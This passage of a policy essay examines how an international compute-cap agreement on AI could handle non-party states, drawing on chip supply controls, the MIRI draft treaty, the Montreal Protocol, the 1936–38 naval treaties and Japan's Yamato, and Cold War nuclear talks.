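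The convention began with 87 members and now has 193. There is some evidence that the trade rules helped persuade states to join. The United States Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect, after American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. But senators also heard military and diplomatic arguments, so the warning may not have decided the vote. Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed out despite the trade restrictions. The rules probably influence states that want to trade in chemicals more than states that think their security depends on staying out.

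The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Article 4 required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and, after an amendment, to stop exporting to them in 1993. The ban later extended to products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and air conditioners. Parties also promised to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies for such exports.

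Article 4 has an exception to its trade ban that would suit C. A non-party can keep trading if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds that it is complying with the limits.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the trade ban, because chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea more plausibly joined to protect its trade, since it exported refrigerators and cars and joined in 1992, before the ban on products took effect.

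The protocol's design also helped. It could enter into force only once states with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a state that stayed out lost access to most of the market. An AI agreement could copy that rule. But the burden of joining would be harder to reduce, because C would have to give up building more advanced AI, and there is no substitute for that as there was for CFCs.

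### What two AI drafts would deny

Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the four proposals with numerical caps restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment. These are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft with the 10^24 FLOP limit. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every intellectual task.

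| Measure | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | non-parties | buyers judged risky |
| Finished AI chips | normally refused to non-parties | licences, with a quota for each buyer |
| Chip-making equipment | normally refused to non-parties | a register of critical items; violators lose access |
| Chip production | monitored, with an optional yearly limit | national quotas |
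| Rented chips | allowed under monitoring; a ban is optional | identity checks on large customers |
| If an outsider builds anyway | sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or attack | sanctions and loss of supplies |

The MIRI draft starts with the parties' own chips, because an unregistered chip can leave the country unnoticed. Within 120 days, each party has to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit. The owners keep the chips but register their serial numbers, and the party updates its register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body. A broken chip counts as working until that body certifies its destruction, so an owner can't report chips as scrap and sell them to C.

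Inspectors would monitor new chips from the production of logic dies and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reach a declared site. A factory where this isn't possible would have to stop making AI chips.

Under the draft, parties can normally sell AI chips to each other, but they can sell the machines that make them only if the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, agree. The drafters are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. They worry that a state might join, build factories and then leave. A state that withdraws would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters know of no treaty that requires as much of a departing member.

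Non-parties would also need permission to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. This would affect far more of C's economy than just AI and, like the Montreal Protocol's ban on products, would give C a reason to join.

Koopmanschap and Barten list a restriction on non-parties' cloud access among the draft's measures, but its articles contain no such restriction, and the drafters mention one only as a further step. C could rent chips in A or B, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for a forbidden training run. This is better for A and B than C owning the chips, because they can see how C uses them and can switch them off. A complete ban on renting would give C another reason to build its own.

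Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more flexible system. They model their production quotas partly on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly limits on making controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need. A buyer's quota would depend on who it is and what it wants the chips for, so C might still get some. If A and B sold C 10,000 chips a year for three years, C's stock would grow by 30,000, but A and B's uncertainty about its size would hardly change. A and B could also make next year's quota depend on C showing them this year's chips.

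### Few suppliers, in few countries

A cut-off is only possible because so few companies can make the necessary parts. Only one company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, and only three make high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging is another bottleneck. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this step and that nobody else can match its scale and quality. TSMC also makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies. According to the MIRI draft, most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three TSMC plants use.

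C needs all of these parts, so A and B don't have to control every supplier. Denying C any one part that it could not make or do without would be enough.

Chip factories would be harder to inspect than missile plants were. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh trucks leaving certain factories, and sometimes X-ray them, to look for large missile parts. AI chips are small and look much like other chips from the outside. MIRI suggests using cameras and spot checks to count the parts at each stage and confirm that factories dispose of faulty ones properly. Inside the factory, inspectors can identify AI chips by their large memory and matrix multiplication circuits.

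The bottlenecks are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. If A and B are the United States and China, they can't cut off C by themselves. Taiwan is the most awkward case because its disputed status makes it hard to admit as a party. A ban on trade with non-parties could therefore apply to the place that makes most of the chips. The MIRI draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan isn't a member, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

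Koopmanschap and Barten expect the chip industry to stay concentrated for some years, and think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today. That is reassuring about A and B, where a secret factory would be a breach, but C, as a non-party, can build one openly.

### The chips that would still arrive

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of this policy, though they were meant to slow China down rather than to make its chips possible to count. They have left China with three sources of new chips.

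China's own production would continue under any foreign ban. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026. Roughly a third of the chips depend on foreign or smuggled memory, so a perfect ban on memory would end their production once stockpiles ran out. The other two-thirds seem to use Chinese memory.

Smuggling has continued throughout the export controls, and an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. A treaty might do better, since more governments would be looking for smuggled chips and every chip would have a registered owner. But smuggling would probably also become more profitable as legal sales stopped.

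The United States has also agreed to license some sales of the H200. In August 2026 it was still uncertain whether any of the chips would arrive, but ten customers buying the reported maximum of 75,000 each would receive more chips than the middle estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. A single government can change its export rules whenever its priorities change, so A and B can't assume that today's limits will hold in three years. A treaty could make the limits more stable by requiring the parties to agree on any change.

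### Which states a cut-off could hold back

In November 2025 MIRI argued that an agreement could work without worldwide membership if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. Scher and Thiergart argue that by concentrating chips in fewer countries, export controls reduce the number of governments that have to take part in verification. They add that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and protected its models from theft, it might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term.

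This argument is convincing for a state that imports all its chips. If C has 5,000 chips when the agreement starts and no chip industry, A and B can hold it near that number by watching a few suppliers and smuggling routes. C could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP on those chips in about six days, so they are already a danger under a cap of that size, but under a cap of 10^27 they would not be one for many years.

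The argument fails for a state that makes its own chips. At its expected 2026 production rate, Huawei would need a little over two months to make 160,000 H100-equivalents, the most that A and B could tolerate under the 10^27 limit with a response time of 180 days. China already has about two million chips.

The MIRI draft doesn't really dispute this. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It makes both countries founding members and says that no agreement would be viable without them. According to the draft, a US-China agreement without global enforcement would still fail within perhaps a couple of years, when the next country caught up, so it proposes supply controls to prevent that.

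Supply controls could still be useful with China outside the agreement, but for the different purpose of keeping China behind. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so the controls may do this for some time. That helps if A and B mainly fear being overtaken, but not much if they think one large training run anywhere would be a disaster.

Even if every major chip producer joined the agreement, some chips would escape monitoring. MIRI guesses that the parties' own territory would still contain between 10,000 and 500,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents. Ten thousand could reach the draft's cap in three days. MIRI hopes the number will be low enough not to matter much but admits this is hard to predict.

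One reader of MIRI's post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying these chips and hiring researchers whom the ban had put out of work. MIRI replied that there would be few unwanted chips to buy, because owners could still legally use theirs to run existing models. It also expects governments to crack down on smuggling and few people to have the necessary skills. A cartel would probably find it harder than a state to run thousands of chips unnoticed for months. Even so, a cut-off aimed at states also has to cover private buyers.

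### Self-sufficiency and lost information

A cut-off gives C a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and some evidence from China fits this. Under American controls, Huawei designed a chip around slower memory that China can probably make itself, and the company expected to almost double its total output in 2026. But China might have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and nobody can observe how fast its industry would have grown without the controls. Restricting chipmaking equipment as well as chips, as the MIRI draft does, should slow the growth of C's industry. If the restrictions delay self-sufficiency by five years and the agreement only needs to last for three, A and B might decide that the delay is worth giving C a stronger reason to pursue it.

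Self-sufficiency also makes C harder to count, since legal imports are the easiest part of its stock to estimate. The figures for China show how much this matters:

| Source of chips in China | Middle estimate | Width of the range | Width per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 170,000 | 37,000 |
| Domestic production | 900,000 | 540,000 | 60,000 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 1,310,000 | 200,000 |

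If the ranges scale with the number of chips, a ban that turned legal imports into smuggled ones would make C's total less certain unless it cut the number to less than about a fifth of what it was. The ban would still leave C with fewer chips, so A and B have to decide whether they would rather face a larger stock they can measure or a smaller one they can't.

They could get some of both through the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe or through supervised rental. Either would give C less reason to smuggle chips or make its own, and would also leave records. But a state that fears being cut off later may build its own chip factories even if its current quota is generous.

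### Enforcing the cut-off by force

The hardest question is what A and B do if C builds a dangerous system anyway. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on economic pressure, such as cutting off machines, design software and updates to the software chips need to run. This pressure works best against a state that still depends on foreign suppliers and barely works against one that has replaced them.

The MIRI draft goes much further and allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the danger has passed. The party must explain publicly what it is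 targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

A single party can decide to act, and the governing council reviews the decision only afterwards. The draft also defines a threat broadly, presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A company in C that trained an ordinary chatbot with that much compute could therefore make C a target, even though C had never accepted the limit.

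The legal basis is weak too. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would probably not count a training run as one.

The drafters think that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out, because C knows the consequences in advance. They also argue that written limits make abuse less likely. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone to be willing to destroy another country's data centres even at the risk of retaliation. The threat then depends on C believing that A and B hold this view. If C doubts that they do, it may go ahead, and A and B would have to attack or back down, either of which could be disastrous if C has nuclear weapons.

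A threat of force also makes C harder to monitor. If A and B may bomb its data centres, C has reason to hide them, much as Iraq had reason to obstruct inspectors after 1991. The more C hides, the more A and B must rely on estimates, and estimates made under similar conditions have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The draft cites as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its enrichment plant, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. It acknowledges that these show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures will work. Iran and Iraq were also parties to the NPT, so they had accepted obligations that C has not.

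Syria is a closer parallel, though the draft does not cite it. It was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The threat persuaded Syria to join after thirteen years of restrictions on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals had failed to do so. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and in 2017 international investigators blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack.

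## Treaty clauses for a non-party's build-up, and the naval case of 1938

A and B may never learn what C has. If they still want a cap, they can agree in advance on what happens if C turns out to have more than they assumed. They can leave room under the cap, let parties exceed it or withdraw from the agreement, make the agreement expire soon, or delay its start until certain states join.

### Five kinds of clause

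Headroom is the gap between what the parties have now and what the cap allows. With enough of it, A and B can respond to a build-up in C without invoking a clause or accusing anyone. Suppose each wants to be able to own twice as many chips as C, and their best estimate is that C has 60,000. A cap of 120,000 chips each would be enough if the estimate is right, but if C could have as many as 180,000, they need a cap of 360,000. However, either party can fill the headroom whatever C does, and probably will if it expects the other to. A higher cap also leaves a smaller safety margin. If the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP and danger begins at 10^27, a cap of 10^26 leaves a factor of ten for headroom and a factor of ten for safety.

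An escalator clause lets parties exceed a limit if a non-party exceeds it or threatens their security. The rest of the agreement, including its inspections, stays in force. The London naval treaty of 1930 had such a clause because France and Italy had not accepted its limits on smaller warships. If one party thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could build more, and the other parties could then build proportionately more. A government that already wants to build can abuse such a clause by finding an outsider to blame. But if the other parties have to approve each increase, one of them can block a justified response.

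Withdrawal clauses cover threats that nobody foresaw. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", and later nuclear treaties copied the wording. Because the state judges this for itself, it can leave for a bad reason. A few weeks after inspectors demanded access to its waste stores, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave its treaty with Moscow on missile defences, citing the weapons programmes of states that had never been parties. Withdrawal also ends all of a state's obligations under the treaty at once, and the notice period can be too long. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, but with 100,000 chips C could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 290 days.

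A short treaty term limits how long a wrong guess about C can do harm. When the term ends, A and B can change the cap or drop it without showing that C did anything. AI agreements would need unusually short terms because the number of unknown chips that A and B could tolerate falls as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, that number falls from 160,000 to about 660 in five years.

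The weakness of a short term is that states can prepare for its end. Japan belonged to two earlier naval treaties that expired at the end of 1936. Its designers began studying much larger battleships in 1934 and finished the last preliminary study in July 1936. The navy ordered two ships in March 1937. The navy minister told the Japanese parliament in secret testimony that the coming period without a treaty would bring "freedom of action", according to an essay on NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons.

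Finally, an agreement can make its entry into force depend on ratification by the states that its members worry about. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. No state has to give up testing under the treaty while a rival on the list remains free to test, but any of the 44 can block the treaty by not ratifying it. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, which is also on the list, objected from the start that the clause put it under pressure to join. The treaty's monitoring stations are nonetheless already working, and they recorded all six of North Korea's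 nuclear tests.

A compute cap would need a much shorter list of required states, perhaps only the United States and China, because each additional state could block the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's rule, which required a share of world consumption instead of named states, would work badly. Even if an agreement had to cover 90% of the world's AI computing power, it could take effect without China, whose companies own only about 5%.

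### A battleship limit without Japan

Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in London in March 1936. Japan had left the conference in January, and Italy did not sign. The powers could not agree on the total size of each navy, so the treaty limited only the size of ships and their guns. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel.

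The treaty took effect once its signatories had ratified it, so Japan could not delay it by staying out. It was due to expire at the end of 1942, with talks about a successor to begin in late 1940. Each party also had to tell the others about any warship its shipyards were building for a non-party. A compute agreement could similarly require A and B to tell each other about chips their companies sell or rent to C.

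The limit on guns was 14 inches, but it would rise automatically to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making. Japan refused at the end of March, according to *Naval Armament Programmes*, a June 1937 newspaper report on Papers Past, and the limit rose.

The date came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, according to the naval historian Matthew Wright on the website Navy General Board. Britain expected Japan to refuse, but Japanese diplomats would not say so before the deadline, and Britain ended up with three more ships with 14-inch guns. The United States was on a different schedule and could fit 16-inch guns to its new ships. An automatic clause only helps a party that can still change its plans when the date arrives.

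The 35,000-ton limit on ship size did not rise automatically, so a party that wanted to exceed it had to rely on one of two articles.

| | Article 25 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a non-party authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | another change of circumstances materially affects a party's security |
| Who decides that it has happened | the text does not say | the party itself |
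| What a party may change | the limits on ships and guns, and its building programme | its building programme |
| For how long | until the treaty expires | the current year |
| Before acting | notice, reasons and three months for consultation | the same |

Article 25 allowed large departures from the limits, and each party could decide how far it needed to go, but only if a ship existed or somebody had authorised one. Article 26 was easier to invoke but allowed only a small change.

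### The question and the refusal

American diplomats had expected trouble for more than a year. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1936) reported that foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons to make existing ones obsolete. The British ambassador had told him that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Japan's navy minister had just said publicly that the navy would keep its shipbuilding secret, and Grew concluded that only a formal question would get an answer.

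The three parties asked that question on 5 February 1938 and gave Japan until 20 February to reply. According to a chronology on ibiblio, they wrote that reports of oversized Japanese ships "must be deemed to be authentic" unless Japan gave explicit assurances. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that without such assurances the three would resume their liberty of action (Hansard, 1938).

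Reports of the ships' size differed. Officials in Washington believed there were one or two ships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes", according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Time gave the rumoured size as 46,000 tons.

Japan refused on 12 February. Papers Past's *Details Refused* summarises its reply and an accompanying statement. Japan thought it unfair to imply that it was breaking treaties it had not signed, and saw no logic in treating its refusal to supply information as evidence that it was building oversized ships. It said it could not risk disclosing its plans because its navy was smaller than the British and American ones. It offered to discuss limits on the total size of navies, but not on ships and guns alone, and warned that it would change its own plans if the others built more. Naval officers in Tokyo called the notes an affront and said the notes had hardened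 the views of more moderate colleagues.

Japan was right that it had broken no obligation, and an innocent state could have given the same reasons, including a weaker force's need for secrecy. But Japan was building oversized ships, as the notes alleged, and had begun work on the first, the Yamato, three months before the question arrived.

### A suspicion under a clause written for a fact

The three parties did not know this. Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship beyond the limits in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram of 8 March that President Roosevelt had approved. He therefore thought Article 25 "open to serious objection", but he also thought that Japan's refusal to give information definitely affected American security.

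Hull's argument differs from the one in the February notes, which treated Japan's silence as a sign that the rumours were true. Japan's reply that silence proves nothing is a fair answer to the notes but not to Hull, because a government that cannot find out what a rival is building has to plan for the larger ships whether or not they exist.

The Americans disagreed among themselves about what to do. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* sets out the views of the US Navy and of Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference.

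| | US Navy | Norman Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | the United States alone | together with Britain, and at the same time |
| Which limits to drop | those for all types of ship | only those for ships the country would really build |
| Which article | 25 | 26 |

The Navy wanted to decide for itself what national defence required. Davis thought acting alone would leave the United States exposed to Japan, and dropping every limit would make a later disarmament treaty much harder. He preferred Article 26 because the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship.

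Davis was more honest about the evidence, but the treaty article he favoured did not clearly permit what the United States wanted. Moffat noted that Article 26 applied to building programmes for the current year, whereas Article 25 would lift the limits on size for the rest of the treaty. In his telegram, Hull tried to get round this by reading "depart" as covering the size of ships as well as their number. He referred only to "this article", but he probably meant Article 26, since Article 25 already covered size explicitly.

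France was the most reluctant. According to another telegram published by the U.S. State Department, a French diplomat, Cambon, told the British and Americans that his government had not been able to "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building such ships. He added that overturning the treaty would have grave consequences for France, since other countries would start building battleships of more than 35,000 tons.

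The parties finally used Article 25. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, the Americans still considered Article 26 legally safer but agreed not to insist on it. Although Article 25 was about ships, the text they suggested gave Japan's refusal to discuss ships as the reason for using it. The treaty had given nobody the job of deciding whether the article's condition was met, so no court or committee could object. Japan could complain, but it had no rights under a treaty it had not joined.

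### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Talks began on 31 March and ended on 30 June 1938, the three months that Article 25 allowed for consultation. The United States had first wanted no upper limit, and then one of at least 45,000 tons. Wright reports that the British wanted about 40,000. A 45,000-ton ship that met British requirements would have been too wide for Britain's home dockyards, although the head of naval construction thought they could accept one of 43,000 tons if pushed.

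The three signed a protocol that set a limit of 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, but this was the lowest the parties could agree on. He said Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard).

The default in Article 25 explains some of this. If the talks had failed, each party could have built whatever it liked after three months, so Britain could get a limit only by accepting one high enough for the United States. If the old limit had stayed in force until everyone agreed on a new one, Britain and France would have had the stronger position, but either could also have blocked any response to Japan. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) defended the drafters' choice on these grounds, arguing that a right a state could use only jointly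 with others would have been no real right for a state threatened alone.

The agreement survived the escalator clause, which France had feared might destroy it. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported that the Soviet Union followed in July. Italy, which had refused to sign in 1936, acceded in December, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The looser limit covered more states than the strict one had, at least on paper and for a little over a year, until the war began.

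The clause also seems to have served as an excuse. The American navy was already considering faster battleships in late 1937 because its existing designs seemed too slow to work with the fleet, and its first sketches, finished in early 1938, came to just over 49,000 tons. The concern about Japan may still have been sincere, but the United States would probably have wanted a higher limit even if Japan had answered.

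Germany's use of its own escalation rights was more dubious. National Library of New Zealand's *Escalation Rights*, a press report from January 1939, says that Germany cited American building plans and Britain's unwillingness to slow its rearmament. Article 26 of the 1936 treaty ruled out this sort of excuse among its parties, because ships that a party built within the limits did not count as a change of circumstances. An AI agreement should have the same exclusion, so that one party cannot use another's permitted growth as a reason to exceed the cap.

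### How large the ships really were

The Yamato and its sister ship, the Musashi, each had a standard displacement of about 62,000 to 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Some accounts give figures near 70,000 tons, which include fuel. NavWeaps, drawing mainly on a book by the historian John Prados, traces what foreign governments believed about the ships, and Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) adds a report from the American archives.

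| Date | Source of the estimate | Tons | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1936 | attachés in Tokyo | up to 50,000 | 16 inches or more |
| About January 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| About January 1938 | Italian attaché | 46,000, perhaps 50,000 | 16 inches |
| About January 1938 | Soviet attaché | barely over 35,000 | 16 inches |
| November 1941 | American attaché | 40,000 | 16 inches |
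| October 1942 | US naval intelligence | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| February 1944 | American ship designers | at least 60,000 | 18 inches |
| August 1944 | US naval intelligence bulletin | 40,000 | 16 inches |
| Actual | | 62,000 to 64,000 | 18.1 inches |

The estimates got worse as the ships neared completion. In October 1942, when both were in service, American naval intelligence thought they were exactly as large as the old treaty limit allowed, partly because the Japanese navy disguised the guns as a "special type" of 16-inch gun even in its own messages. After an aircraft photographed one of the ships in February 1944, the designers worked out its size and guns almost correctly, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical.

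The rumour of 46,000 tons was about 27% too low. The error was proportionally larger for the excess over the treaty limit, which was about 28,000 tons rather than 11,000. But for Article 25 the governments only needed to know whether the ships were larger than 35,000 tons, and they got that right because the true size was so far above the limit that a large error didn't matter.

The error mattered more for the new limit of 45,000 tons. A ship of that size would have roughly matched the rumoured Japanese ships, but the real ones were far larger. It's unclear whether better intelligence would have changed the figure, because Britain could not have docked anything larger and American ships had to fit through the Panama Canal. In the end the error did the parties little harm. Aircraft sank both Japanese ships, and the Yamato used its main guns against enemy ships in only one battle.

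A and B cannot rely on the same luck. If they estimated that C had 120,000 chips, and that estimate was too low by the same proportion as the rumour, C would have about 164,000, just over the 160,000 they could tolerate under a cap of 10^27 FLOP with a response time of 180 days. An escalator clause is safest when its threshold is far enough below the danger level that an ordinary error doesn't leave a dangerous stock undetected.

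### Proof, suspicion or refusal

Given the naval case, A and B have to choose what should trigger an escalator clause. An agreement with a cap of 10^27 FLOP could use any of the following versions.

| Trigger | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Proof | A party may exceed the cap if a joint technical panel finds that a non-party has more than 160,000 H100-equivalents. |
| Suspicion | A party may exceed the cap if it considers that a non-party's computing power threatens its security. |
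| Refusal | A party may exceed the cap if a non-party has not, within 15 days of a request, made a declaration that the parties can check. |

To compare them, consider two cases. In the first, a false alarm, C has 20,000 chips, but A and B's analysts have counted smuggled chips twice and think it has 200,000. In the second, a real build-up, C has 300,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 96 days, but the analysts think it has 100,000.

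| Trigger | False alarm | Real build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the cap stays, unless the panel repeats the analysts' mistake | the cap stays, probably until after C's run |
| Suspicion | either party can drop the cap | a party can act at once, but its own estimate gives it no reason to |
| Refusal | the cap stays if C answers | the parties can act if C refuses, or if its answer fails a check |

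Requiring proof protects the cap from rumours and pretexts, but the proof may never arrive. The requirement would have been useless in the naval case, because the American navy went to war with Japan without proof that the Japanese ships exceeded 35,000 tons, and in October 1942 its best estimate was that they did not. A panel's members must also agree, and a party that favours the cap can keep asking for more evidence, as France could have done in 1938.

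A clause triggered by suspicion avoids this delay because each party judges for itself. But a party that wants to leave the cap can nearly always find something suspicious in a state that publishes nothing. The other party would probably follow, and A and B could end up racing each other in response to chips that C does not have.

Everyone can see a refusal, so the parties don't have to reveal their intelligence sources or agree on an estimate. They also don't need to have noticed the build-up, as long as they ask C routinely and not just when they are worried.

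A refusal is stronger evidence that C is over the limit if harmless states rarely refuse. Suppose A and B think there is a 20% chance that C is over the limit, and that a state over the limit would refuse 95% of the time. If harmless states refuse 60% of the time, because they value secrecy or resent the question, a refusal raises the chance only to 28%. If they refuse 10% of the time, it raises the chance to 70%. Japan's claim that silence proves nothing is therefore nearly right when most outsiders stay silent. A and B can make silence more informative by making it easy for C to answer, for example by letting C lodge its figures with a third body that keeps them secret.

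An answer also has to be checkable. The notes of 1938 contained only a request for assurances, and Japan could have lied in reply. Germany lied to Britain about its new battleship, the Bismarck, saying it would displace 35,000 tons when the ship came to about 41,000. Under a clause that accepted any answer, a dishonest state would escape the consequences that an honest but secretive one would face.

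Another weakness of the refusal trigger is that it gives C control over A and B's agreement, since C could end the cap by saying nothing. If C wants the agreement to collapse, it can refuse, and it can threaten to refuse whenever it wants something from A and B.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A and B could limit this power by letting a refusal justify only a small, temporary increase. For example, after a refusal each party could triple the cap for one year, but the increase would end as soon as C made a declaration that passed a check. They could exceed the cap without limit for the rest of the agreement only if they had proof. This resembles the difference between Articles 26 and 25, except that the smaller step would clearly apply to the cap itself.

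In the false alarm, where C has 20,000 chips and stays silent, A and B would then spend at most a year under a looser cap, and C could end that period sooner by answering. Japan had no such incentive in 1938, because the protocol had no provision for restoring the old limit if Japan decided to cooperate. In the real build-up, A and B could start preparing when C refused instead of waiting for proof.

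An AI agreement would need a much shorter timetable than the naval one. The naval parties took 145 days from their question to the new limit, which was acceptable when ships took years to build. The Yamato entered service almost four years after the question. Even then the response was late, because the Iowa, the first American battleship built to the new limit, entered service 14 months after the Yamato. If A and B also took 145 days to change their cap, C could use 300,000 chips to finish its run 49 days before the change.

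Suppose A and B give C 15 days to answer and themselves 30 days to consult. If C starts its run on the day they ask, 51 days of the run will remain when the consultation ends. To finish a run of the same size by the time C does, A and B would need about 570,000 chips ready to use. So an escalator clause for compute also depends on headroom, because permission to build more is of little use to a party that must first buy the chips.

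A clause that lets A and B exceed the cap is also of little use if they don't want to build more. In 1938, building larger battleships was a sensible response to another state's larger battleships. The same reasoning applies if A and B have a cap because they fear that C will overtake them. But if they believe that any system above the cap could cause a disaster, exceeding it because C has done so means they face two dangerous systems instead of one. In that case, the clause should allow responses other than a higher cap, such as cutting off C's supplies, strengthening defences against what its system might do, or calling an emergency meeting and inviting C.

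## Nuclear negotiations held up or reshaped by states outside them

The naval powers of 1938 only had to revise an existing treaty. In nuclear negotiations, outside states have more often affected whether there was a treaty at all. Sometimes the negotiators did not know what capabilities an outside state had, and sometimes they knew but argued over whether to count them.

### British and French submarines in the 1972 agreement

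In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on long-range missiles. Britain had four submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and France was building a fleet of five. Neither country took part in the talks or kept its submarines secret. The Soviet Union raised the issue of these submarines because British missiles could destroy Moscow just as American ones could.

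The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 froze US and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, and the United States up to 44 with 710. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet delegation said in a unilateral statement that it would accept 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The Americans had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies, about what Britain had and France planned. If the allies added submarines beyond those in service or under construction, the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more of its own.

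Only the Soviet side recognised this escalator clause. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept the reasoning behind it. The Soviet delegation repeated its statement on the day of the signing, and both governments signed anyway. The disagreement probably suited them both, because Moscow could say it had reserved a right and Washington could tell its allies it had conceded nothing.

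In November 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, dropped his demand for an allowance for British and French forces and agreed with President Ford on equal totals of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. Article XII of the treaty that followed in 1979 banned each side from getting around the limits through other states. This addressed the risk that the United States would arm its allies, but it did not satisfy Moscow, because Washington agreed a year later to sell Britain its new Trident missiles.

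### Compensation for 162 missiles

The issue came back in November 1981, when talks on intermediate-range missiles began in Geneva. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from late 1983. President Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles.

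Soviet negotiators answered that the West already had such missiles, because Britain and France did. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 missiles in Europe, the same number as Britain and France had together (64 British and 80 French submarine missiles, and 18 French land-based missiles). The United States would have had none, because its allies' missiles would have counted as the whole Western share.

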